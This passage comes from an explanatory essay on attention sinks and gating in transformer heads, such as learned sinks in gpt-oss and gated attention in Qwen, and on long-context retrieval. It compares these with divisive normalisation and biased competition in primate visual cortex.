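OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn the extra score during training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has its own learned term in the denominator, which allows it to "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so this adds only 2,304 numbers to its 117 billion parameters. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the software appends the learned score to the real scores, applies softmax, and discards the learned score's share without rescaling the rest. Su and colleagues note that MiMo-V2-Flash has the same feature.

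This design turns out to be equivalent to a gate on the head's whole output. Let b be the sink's score, and let Z again stand for exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ), the ordinary softmax denominator. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Z)

Multiplying and dividing by Z splits this into two factors:

aⱼ = [exp(sⱼ) / Z] × [Z / (exp(b) + Z)]

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the second factor by Z gives 1/(1 + exp(b)/Z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(log Z − b))), which is the sigmoid of log Z − b. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. They use it to speed up models with learned sinks by running standard attention code and multiplying its output by this sigmoid gate.

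For scores of 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.408. With a sink score of 5, the gate is the sigmoid of −2.592, which is 0.070.

| Token | Softmax weight | Gate | Weight with the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.665 | 0.070 | 0.046 |
| sat | 0.245 | 0.070 | 0.017 |
| The | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.006 |

The three words had the same weights beside a real sink token with a score of 5. A sink with a value of zero is therefore already a gate, whether it is a token or a learned number. A real token's score depends on the query, so the gate's threshold can vary from one position to the next, while b is fixed once training ends. The values of real first tokens are short but not zero, though Fu and colleagues found that setting them to exactly zero barely affected performance.

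The gate multiplies every word's weight by the same number, so "cat" still has 2.718 times the weight of "sat". The sink restores log Z, Pitis's measure of the whole menu's value. The gate is more than half open when log Z exceeds b, so the head in effect compares the menu with an outside option.

Models with a built-in sink sometimes still form one on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds sinks on the BOS token in the smaller gpt-oss model, mainly in its middle layers, even though the model has learned sinks. Its hypothesis is that the learned sink has no value vector, so it can silence a head but cannot add a constant to the residual stream, and the model continues to use BOS for that. Fu and colleagues mention that the first token can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has learned sinks. The hypothesis fits the evidence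 from image models, where some sinks silence heads and others add a nearly constant vector. But the need for a constant doesn't always produce a first-token sink, since Gu and colleagues' small models had none once they had an extra key with a value of zero.

### Gates that depend on the current token

A more direct approach keeps softmax as it is and adds a gate after it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 ways of doing this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). The best one resembles the gates in the image models. It scales each entry of a head's weighted average before the output matrix is applied. The scaling factors come from multiplying the current token's vector by a learned matrix and applying a sigmoid.

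Most of the comparisons used a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06% |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17% |
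| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02% |
| One per entry, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05% |

The attention weights in all these models still add up to one, so that constraint doesn't produce large sinks if the head's output can be turned off in another way. When the gate is nearly closed, it hardly matters where the weight goes, so moving it to a harmless token brings little benefit. The last row supports this explanation, because a gate that can't go below 0.5 barely reduces the sink. A gate on the values is also a poor substitute, since it depends on the token being read and can't turn the head off for one query while leaving it on for another.

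Much of the improvement in perplexity from gating probably comes from adding a non-linear step rather than from letting a head decline. The gate that never falls below 0.5 achieves nearly half of the improvement (0.126 out of 0.265) with the sink still in place. Rescaling each head's output to a standard length, which prevents the output from shrinking towards zero, achieves about two-thirds, lowering perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues point out that the value and output matrices normally act one straight after the other and so amount to a single matrix of limited rank. Any non-linear step between them lets the head compute more.

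Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In a longer run at the higher rate, the ungated model failed to train. Qiu and colleagues suggest that gates help by shrinking the largest activations, from about 1,053 to 94 on average, which reduces rounding errors. Gates improved quality less in a model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, lowering perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13.

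The largest benefit appeared on long texts. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest they had trained on. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes. That is plausible, since Gemma's apostrophe head seems to rely on slowly rotating pairs to locate its sink, which a gated head doesn't need to do.

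Miller had dismissed an earlier gating proposal because it added millions of parameters, but one gate per head adds only 1.6 million to this 15-billion-parameter model. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with gated attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also lists Kimi K3, which has gates in the quarter of its layers that still use softmax attention.

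The same paper reports an inconclusive test of gating in models with about a million parameters. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 26.1% with gating, but it ranged from 9% to 46% across the three ungated runs. A model has to learn to close its gates, and after this brief training they still averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen model.

### Heads as experts

If every head has a gate, an attention layer resembles a mixture of experts, in which a router activates only some parts of a layer for each token. Fu and colleagues develop this comparison, counting ordinary sinks as gates too. They measured how far each head's gate was open on average and found that a few were much more open than the rest, while many stayed nearly shut. This imbalance grew during training, whether the model used standard softmax, learned sinks or explicit gates. In their own 2-billion-parameter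 models, the same heads had the most open gates on different datasets.

They countered this with a penalty during training that encourages the heads in a layer to be equally active on average.

| 2-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | With the balancing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 45.46% | 46.83% |
| Learned sink | 46.35% | 46.50% |
| Explicit gate | 46.30% | 47.70% |

With the penalty, which heads were active varied more with the kind of text. This matters for the idea that a silent head is declining something, because a head that stays shut on almost every text isn't responding to its content and would be better described as "unused" than "abstaining".

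The comparison with experts is also only approximate. In gpt-oss, the router for the feed-forward layers picks the four highest-scoring experts out of 128 or 32, depending on the model, so selecting one expert means leaving out another. The gates on attention heads don't compete in this way, so all the heads in a layer could be open at once, or all closed.

### Flattening the blend instead

Neither sinks nor a single gate per head can change the relative weights of real tokens. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, see this as a limitation and modify the weights themselves. Their rule multiplies each softmax weight by a number α between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token, and then adds the same small amount to every weight:

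new weight = α × aⱼ + (m − α) / N

N is the number of keys and m is a running average of α from training. Suppose m is 0.5 and N is 3, with all three words visible.

| Token | Softmax | α = 0.8 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.665 | 0.432 | 0.233 |
| sat | 0.245 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
| The | 0.090 | −0.028 | 0.118 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The total weight is the same in both cases because the added amounts make up for the change in α. When all N keys are visible, α changes how much more weight the best matches get than the others, but not the total. A low α brings the head closer to a plain average, and a high α can give poor matches negative weights. Early in a text, where fewer than N tokens are visible, the total varies with α because the added amounts don't fully offset the change.

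Bae and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to imitate larger ones. At 3 billion, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 60.8% with softmax, 61.6% with either a learned sink or gates, 62.4% with their rule, and 63.1% with their rule and gates combined. The gain from combining them suggests that adjusting the blend helps in a way that scaling the output doesn't. But these are single comparisons between small models, and the final training losses differed by at most 0.02.

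### A million tokens

An outside option with a fixed score becomes less effective as the text gets longer. Suppose the sink scores 5 and every real token is irrelevant and scores 0. With 20 tokens, Z is 20 and the gate is 0.12, so the head contributes little. With 1,000 tokens the gate is 0.87, and with a million it is 0.9998. The irrelevant tokens together outweigh the sink, much as a second identical bus drew passengers from the car. To keep the gate at 0.12 with a million tokens, the irrelevant tokens would have to score about 11 points lower.

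Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested learned sinks at this scale. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a question and a collection of documents, then output the code of the document that answers the question. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the largest test used 10,000, or about a million tokens. The table shows how often the model's first answer was correct on web search questions. A dense retriever is a standard search tool that compares one vector per document with the question's vector.

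| Method | 500 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| Learned sink | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| Scores multiplied by log n | 95.5% | about 17% |
| Only the 256 best-matching documents | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Dense retriever | 95.5% | 20.2% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the same problem as this small model. Without any training for the task, it fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test.

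In the layer where the model selects the first digit of its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000. The output vector became only about a third shorter, but with 10,000 documents almost all of it came from the wrong ones.

A sink helps little with this because, as the gate equation shows, it scales the contributions of right and wrong documents by the same factor for given scores, so a share of 1% stays at 1%. An explicit gate on the whole head has the same limitation. Multiplying the scores by log n, as Nakanishi proposed, does change the proportions, and so does removing most of the documents before the final layers. The published measurements of sinks in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 accepts a million, but its developers report benchmark scores for that length, not where the attention goes.

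### An oscillator with a threshold

*Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) connects declining and competing in a different way, replacing softmax with a model from physics of synchronisation, the process by which coupled pendulums or fireflies fall into step. Each earlier token is an oscillator whose frequency falls as the token gets older. The current token's query sets which content it picks up, and its frequency sets which token age it is tuned to.

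Let Gⱼ measure how well token j matches the query, Δⱼ the gap between the token's frequency and the receiver's, and K the coupling strength. Each token has a pull of K²Gⱼ²/Δⱼ². If the pulls add up to less than one, the receiver doesn't lock on to the tokens, and the pulls are the attention weights. If they add up to more than one, the receiver locks, and every denominator becomes Δⱼ² plus a positive quantity, the same for all tokens, that makes the weights add up to exactly one.

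Suppose K is 1 and two tokens each have a frequency gap of 0.5.

| Match of token 1 | Match of token 2 | Sum of the pulls | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Between the first two rows, token 1 gains weight and token 2 loses nothing. In the third row the receiver has locked, and token 2 loses weight although its own match hasn't changed. Tokens therefore compete only once there is enough signal to compete over. (These weights are shares of the receiver's power. The output multiplies each value by the corresponding amplitude, whose size is the square root of the weight.)

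Small trained networks used both states. In a recall task, the network was given a list of keys with their values and had to return the value for one key, which was sometimes missing from the list. Without any sink, its receivers locked when the key was present and stayed below the threshold when it was missing. In a task that required counting how often a token had appeared, the receivers stayed far below the threshold, where each copy of the token adds its own weight to the total. Softmax without a sink can only give the fraction of the text that the copies make up, because its weights always sum to one. A head in the state that Arola-Fernández and colleagues call "silent" can therefore still carry information.

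The design also avoids the weakness of a fixed outside option. A token's frequency gap grows with its age, and its pull falls with the square of that gap, so old text adds only a limited amount to the total, however much of it there is. On simple stories, the network nearly matched softmax at the length it was trained on and stayed accurate on much longer texts, where softmax lost at least half its accuracy. These networks are tiny, and nobody has yet shown that the design works in a large language model.

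### Walking away or turning down the volume

People who choose can usually refuse every option. A head with a learned sink can do something similar, because the total weight it gives to the tokens falls when they all match badly. By the standards of choice theory, this is an improvement on standard softmax, which doesn't compare the tokens with an outside option.

But the gate equation also supports a more modest description, in which softmax sets what the head reads and the gate sets how much. A gate of 0.070 shrinks the blend without changing its proportions, whereas a shopper who walks away takes nothing home. Training also fixes the value of the outside option for each head, so it doesn't vary with the text, while a shopper's reasons for keeping her money depend on what else she needs.

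Explicit gates fit the modest description even better, because they don't use the scores. The gate in the Qwen models depends only on the current token's vector. If nothing in a text matches a query, a learned sink can respond to the low scores directly, but an explicit gate can respond only if earlier layers have already recorded the absence of a match in that vector.

In Fu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, average accuracy was 46.35% with learned sinks and 46.30% with explicit gates. Sinks should have done clearly better if declining were useful because it responds to the options. The result suggests that models mostly need a way to turn a head's output up or down, though ordinary benchmarks rarely include queries for something that is absent. The oscillator networks' recall task does include them, so running it on large models with sinks and with gates would be a fairer test.

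## Normalisation and selective attention in the brain

Neuroscientists were already using division by a total plus a constant to describe neurons in the visual system decades before Miller proposed it for attention heads. The formula is now part of a leading account of how animals attend to one thing rather than another. Normalisation therefore has an accepted role in selection in the brain, so we can ask how much of that selection is due to the division.

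### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A neuron there responds best to edges at a particular angle in one small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. When the contrast of a striped pattern rises, the neuron fires faster and then levels off. Its response to stripes at a less suitable angle also levels off, but at a lower rate, so the neuron can't simply have reached its maximum rate. Adding a second set of stripes at right angles to the first also weakens the response, even if those stripes don't excite the neuron on their own.

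Heeger (1992) accounted for findings like these with a model in which the neurons inhibit one another. In its simplest form, with Dⱼ for the drive of neuron j (the excitation it gets from the stimulus) and σ for a constant, the response is

Rⱼ = Dⱼ / (σ + D₁ + … + Dₙ)

Divisive normalisation divides a neuron's drive by a constant plus the total drive of a pool of neurons. Raising the contrast of the stripes the neuron prefers increases both its drive and the total, so its response levels off. Adding crossing stripes increases only the total, so the response falls. Softmax has the same form, with exp(sⱼ) as the drive and no constant. Many versions of divisive normalisation also raise the drives to a power, often about 2. In softmax, squaring every drive has the same effect as halving the temperature.

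The constant σ lets total activity fall when the input is weak. Suppose σ is 1 and a pattern drives one neuron four times as strongly as another.

| Strength of the pattern | Drives | Responses | Total | Responses without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.07 and 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Strong | 8 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

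The formula behaves much like softmax for strong patterns, but the neurons barely respond to faint ones. Like the extra 1 in Miller's denominator, the constant allows all the responses to be close to zero, so the brain doesn't need an attention sink when visual input is weak.

In Reynolds and Heeger's *The Normalization Model of Attention* (2009), a neuron fires only if its normalised drive exceeds a threshold, so its response can be exactly zero, unlike a softmax weight. Neurons also don't all share one denominator in which everything counts equally. According to *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*, similar visual features tend to suppress each other more than dissimilar ones do. That makes the brain's rule closer to the nested logit model, where two buses take passengers mainly from each other, than to softmax. Finally, a neuron passes on its normalised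 response directly, whereas an attention weight still has to multiply a value vector.

Normalisation also has many functions in the brain unrelated to attention. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* lists benefits such as letting neurons handle a wide range of inputs and preventing runaway excitation. Reynolds and Heeger compare normalisation to the way the retina adapts to light, and suggest that attention may have evolved to use existing normalisation circuits. If so, the arithmetic view is right about how normalisation began but could still be wrong about what it does now.

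### Two bars in one receptive field

The theory of attention behind this work is biased competition, which Desimone and Duncan (1995) set out in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* as an alternative to the idea of attention as a spotlight. They start from the facts that people can process only a few things at once and can filter out much of what they don't need. For example, when people have to report the black letters in a briefly flashed display, extra black letters make them miss more, but extra white letters have little effect.

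Desimone and Duncan propose that objects compete for processing, and that the brain biases the competition towards whatever matches the attentional template, a short-term description of what the animal needs. Objects compete partly for influence over neurons with large receptive fields. Near the centre of gaze, receptive fields are typically about 0.2 degrees across in the primary visual cortex, 3 degrees in area V4 and 25 degrees in the last area of the object-recognition pathway. A neuron that pooled colour over such a large field might respond the same way to one red object and to two yellow ones.

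Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, tested the theory by recording from 158 neurons in three monkeys. They placed two coloured bars, here called A and B, inside a neuron's receptive field, and two more on the other side of the visual field. The monkey had to watch one of the four places and release a lever when a diamond appeared there. A bright box marked that place for a few trials and then disappeared. The researchers could therefore change where the monkey attended without changing the display.

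A neuron's response to both bars was close to a weighted average of its responses to each bar alone:

response to both = w × (response to A) + (1 − w) × (response to B)

| Where the monkey attended | Weight of A in V2 | Weight of A in V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the receptive field | 53% | 55% |
| Bar A | 69% | 83% |
| Bar B | 24% | 21% |

The last two rows cover only pairs of bars for which attention significantly changed the response. Across all pairs in V2, the weight of A moved less, between 67% and 34%. In the equation, the weights also add up to one. That assumption was roughly right, but attention also raised the average response, by about 5% of a neuron's maximum in V2 and 10–13% in V4.

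This weighted average has the same form as the output of a softmax head with two tokens. The head's separation of weights from values also has a parallel in the brain. In one V4 neuron, a bar had a weight of only 0.33, although the neuron responded more strongly to it than to 13 of the 16 bars paired with it.

Reynolds and colleagues' model explains how this can happen. Each bar both excites and inhibits the neuron, whose response settles at the total excitation divided by the sum of excitation, inhibition and a constant. Suppose A supplies 0.2 of excitation and 1.8 of inhibition, while B supplies 0.9 and 0.1. If we ignore the constant, the neuron's response is 0.1 to A alone, 0.9 to B alone, and 1.1/3, or about 0.37, to both. The response to both equals two-thirds of 0.1 plus one-third of 0.9. A gets twice the weight because it supplies twice as much total input, even though most of that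 input is inhibition.

### A bias applied before the division

Reynolds and Heeger extended this idea to whole populations of neurons. In their model, an "attention field" multiplies each neuron's drive by a gain, which is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that respond to the attended place or feature. Normalisation then divides each result by a total that includes the multiplied drives.

Suppose a neuron responds to upward motion but not downward motion, and its receptive field contains one pattern moving up and another moving down. Both patterns contribute to the denominator, but only the upward one drives the neuron. Suppose also that each pattern has a drive of 1, σ is 0.2, and attention multiplies a drive by 5, the highest gain in Reynolds and Heeger's simulations of this kind of display.

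| Patterns | Attention | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward only | Elsewhere | 1 / (1 + 0.2) | 0.83 |
| Both | Elsewhere | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.45 |
| Both | On upward | 5 / (5 + 1 + 0.2) | 0.81 |
| Both | On downward | 1 / (1 + 5 + 0.2) | 0.16 |

Attending to the upward pattern almost cancels the downward pattern's effect on the upward neuron, while attending to the downward pattern cuts that neuron's response by nearly two-thirds. Attention has not reduced any drive, so the suppression comes entirely from the division. Without the division, the neuron would respond equally whether the animal attended to the downward pattern or to something else.

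This is good evidence for the selection view, at least in the brain. Reynolds and Heeger point out that an earlier model, which applied the attentional gain after normalisation, needed gains below one to produce such reductions. In their own model, the division produces them. They call part of this suppression a "byproduct of normalization", so suppression can help to select even when it is a by-product of the arithmetic.

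The constant matters when a pattern appears alone. With a drive of 0.02, attention raises the response from 0.09 to 0.33, but with a drive of 1, only from 0.83 to 0.96. Reynolds and other colleagues had likewise found in 2000 that attention helped little at high contrast in V4, but Williford and Maunsell found a clear benefit at high contrast in 2006. Reynolds and Heeger's model can produce either result, depending on the pattern's size and how widely the animal spreads its attention. That flexibility is also a weakness, because neither experiment controlled the spread of attention, and Reynolds and Heeger adjusted their simulations to resemble the results.

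The same formula can give nearly all the weight to one input. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes recordings from parts of the monkey brain that specialise in categories of objects, where the response to two objects together often matched the response to one of them instead of the average of the two. Normalisation predicts this when one drive is much larger than the other. If one drive is ten times the other and the exponent is 2, the weaker one accounts for about 1% of the total.

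However, normalisation doesn't determine which stimulus benefits. Reynolds and Heeger assume that the attention field comes from higher areas of the brain, and their equations don't describe how those areas set it. Multiplying a drive by 5 is equivalent to adding log 5, or 1.61, to a softmax score. In the earlier example, adding 1.61 to the score for "The" would raise its weight from 0.090 to 0.331, whatever the reason for the addition.

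Desimone and Duncan describe an experiment that suggests where the bias comes from. A monkey saw a picture, remembered it during a delay, and then had to look at the matching picture when two appeared together. Neurons that responded most strongly to the remembered picture were already more active during the delay, before the competing pictures appeared. Neurons for both pictures responded at first, but within 200 milliseconds the response to the non-matching one fell, about 100 milliseconds before the monkey moved its eyes.

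### Selecting for the sake of acting

One explanation for why a brain selects is that it can't fully analyse everything in view. The psychologist Alan Allport argued instead that the competition is for control of responses. An animal can move its eyes to only one target at a time, however much it sees. The philosopher Wayne Wu has developed this into an account of attention, in which attending to something means selecting it to guide an action. The action can be mental, such as working out a sum.

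Desimone and Duncan think competition probably occurs at several stages between seeing and acting. Desimone (1998) describes stimuli as competing "for control over behaviour", which makes biased competition similar to Allport's view.

On this account, an attention head doesn't attend, because it has no body and performs no actions. But a neuron in V4 doesn't act either. The monkey acts, and the selection in the neuron's receptive field helps it to release a lever at the right moment. It is therefore fairer to compare the monkey with the whole model. Software can turn a language model's tokens into actions, such as running a program or sending a message. If that counts as acting, a head that supplies the model's next word contributes to selection for action, and does so much more clearly than a head that adds almost the same vector at every position.

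Normalisation also occurs in brain circuits closer to action. Some neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex respond more when an eye movement to their preferred target will earn more juice, and less when other targets offer more. The normalisation formula fits these responses well. The drives here reflect how good each option is for the animal, so they come closer to evaluating options against a goal than a query-key match does.

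### A word for too many things

In *No one knows what attention is* (2019), Hommel, Chapman and colleagues say they would rather give up the term "attention". Their title contradicts William James, who wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. They list many abilities called attention, including ignoring distractions, searching for a target, doing two tasks at once and staying alert for a long time. They argue that one mechanism is unlikely to be responsible for all of these.

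They also object that psychologists use "attention" both for what needs explaining and for the explanation. If someone notices a face in a crowd, saying that attention selected it explains little. Attempts to separate attention from neighbouring concepts have also gone badly. Researchers have argued for five decades over whether part of the parietal cortex guides attention or reflects the intention to move. The two are hard to separate because preparing to grasp helps people spot an object of an unusual size, and preparing to point helps them spot one in an unusual place.

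Hommel and colleagues recommend studying particular selection processes and the systems that carry them out. For transformers, this means the name "attention head" is no evidence that heads do what people do when they attend. The paper's complaint about circular explanations also applies. "The model used that word because it attended to it" may only restate that the word had a large weight, which a sink can have too.

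Their argument doesn't show that heads fail to select, though. They think selectivity evolved because an animal with many senses and possible movements has to coordinate them, and that what psychologists call attention is one of the by-products, but they still regard the selection as real. A head's selectivity could likewise be real even if nobody designed the division for that purpose.

### What runs out in a brain and in a head

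Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, compare human attention with attention in transformers. They consider both selective, because tokens compete for weight under softmax, but see a major difference in capacity. Human attention is limited. In a well-known experiment, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A transformer can process all its input in parallel, so Zhao and colleagues regard its attention as a way to extract relationships between tokens rather than a solution to a processing limit.

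Desimone and Duncan suggest that if a nervous system could process the whole visual field in parallel without limit, objects would presumably need to compete only at the last stage, where it produces movements. By the same argument, a transformer would need competition only where it produces the next token. Models trained with sigmoid attention support this to some extent, since they predict text about as well as softmax models without forcing tokens to compete within each attention head.

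But a head that reads every token in parallel still has limited capacity. Its output for each position is a single fixed-length vector, often only 64 or 128 numbers, however many tokens contribute. Adding relevant tokens leaves less room for information about each, much as a neuron can carry less about each object when more are added to its receptive field. Irrelevant tokens can also interfere, as in Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval test, where thousands of wrong documents drowned out the right one.

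Transformers get round this limit partly by making many blends, whereas a person can follow only one or a few things at a time. The larger gpt-oss model has 2,304 heads, each of which computes a separate set of weights for every token, so reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens involves about 2.3 million sets of weights. Nothing forces these sets to favour the same tokens. So it makes little sense to ask what the model as a whole is attending to, though one can usually ask this about a monkey.

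Top-k designs such as DeepSeek's are more like the brain, since they leave tokens out to save computation.

### Is a query a goal?

In biased competition, a goal determines which stimulus should win. If anything in an attention head has that role, it is the query. Desimone and Duncan's template describes what the animal needs and favours inputs that match it, and a query does much the same for keys. A template can specify a colour, a shape or a place, while the query in Gemma's apostrophe head specifies both a character and a position.

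The parallel also holds in the mathematics. Split a head's query q into its average over many texts, q̄, and the remainder, r. Leaving aside the scaling of the scores, the exponential for a token with key k becomes a product:

exp(q · k) = exp(q̄ · k) × exp(r · k)

The factor exp(q̄ · k) is the same for every query, so it resembles the drive of a stimulus that stands out by itself. The factor exp(r · k) depends on the current query, so it resembles Reynolds and Heeger's attention field. Softmax multiplies the two factors before dividing, as their model does. In this analogy, a sink is a token whose first factor is so large that the second outweighs it for few queries.

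Zhao and colleagues would object that a transformer's attention depends entirely on its data. People can direct their attention according to their goals and intentions, whereas an attention head computes its query from the text, using a matrix fixed in training. On this view, the query is just another product of the text rather than a goal that someone brings to it.

Taken alone, that objection would also apply to the monkeys in the recording experiment. They learned where to attend by seeing the bright box, which they understood because of their training. An instruction in a prompt can play the same part as the box. Although the matrices are fixed, the same document can receive different attention weights when the question changes.

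Other differences are harder to dismiss. The monkey kept its template after the box had gone, and Desimone and Duncan report that V4 neurons fired faster when the animal attended to their part of the visual field, even before anything appeared there. A model uses each query in one head at one position and doesn't keep it for later tokens, though it does keep keys and values. The brain also has to coordinate its selection, so that the object the animal recognises is the one it reaches for. Each head has its own query, and any coordination has to come from what the heads read in the residual stream. The monkey also wanted juice and used the template to get it, whereas a query contains no standard of success.

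So a query is more like a very short-lived attentional template than a goal. An instruction in the prompt is a better candidate for the goal. Its keys and values stay in the cache while the model writes, and heads in many layers can draw on them, which changes the queries that later layers compute.
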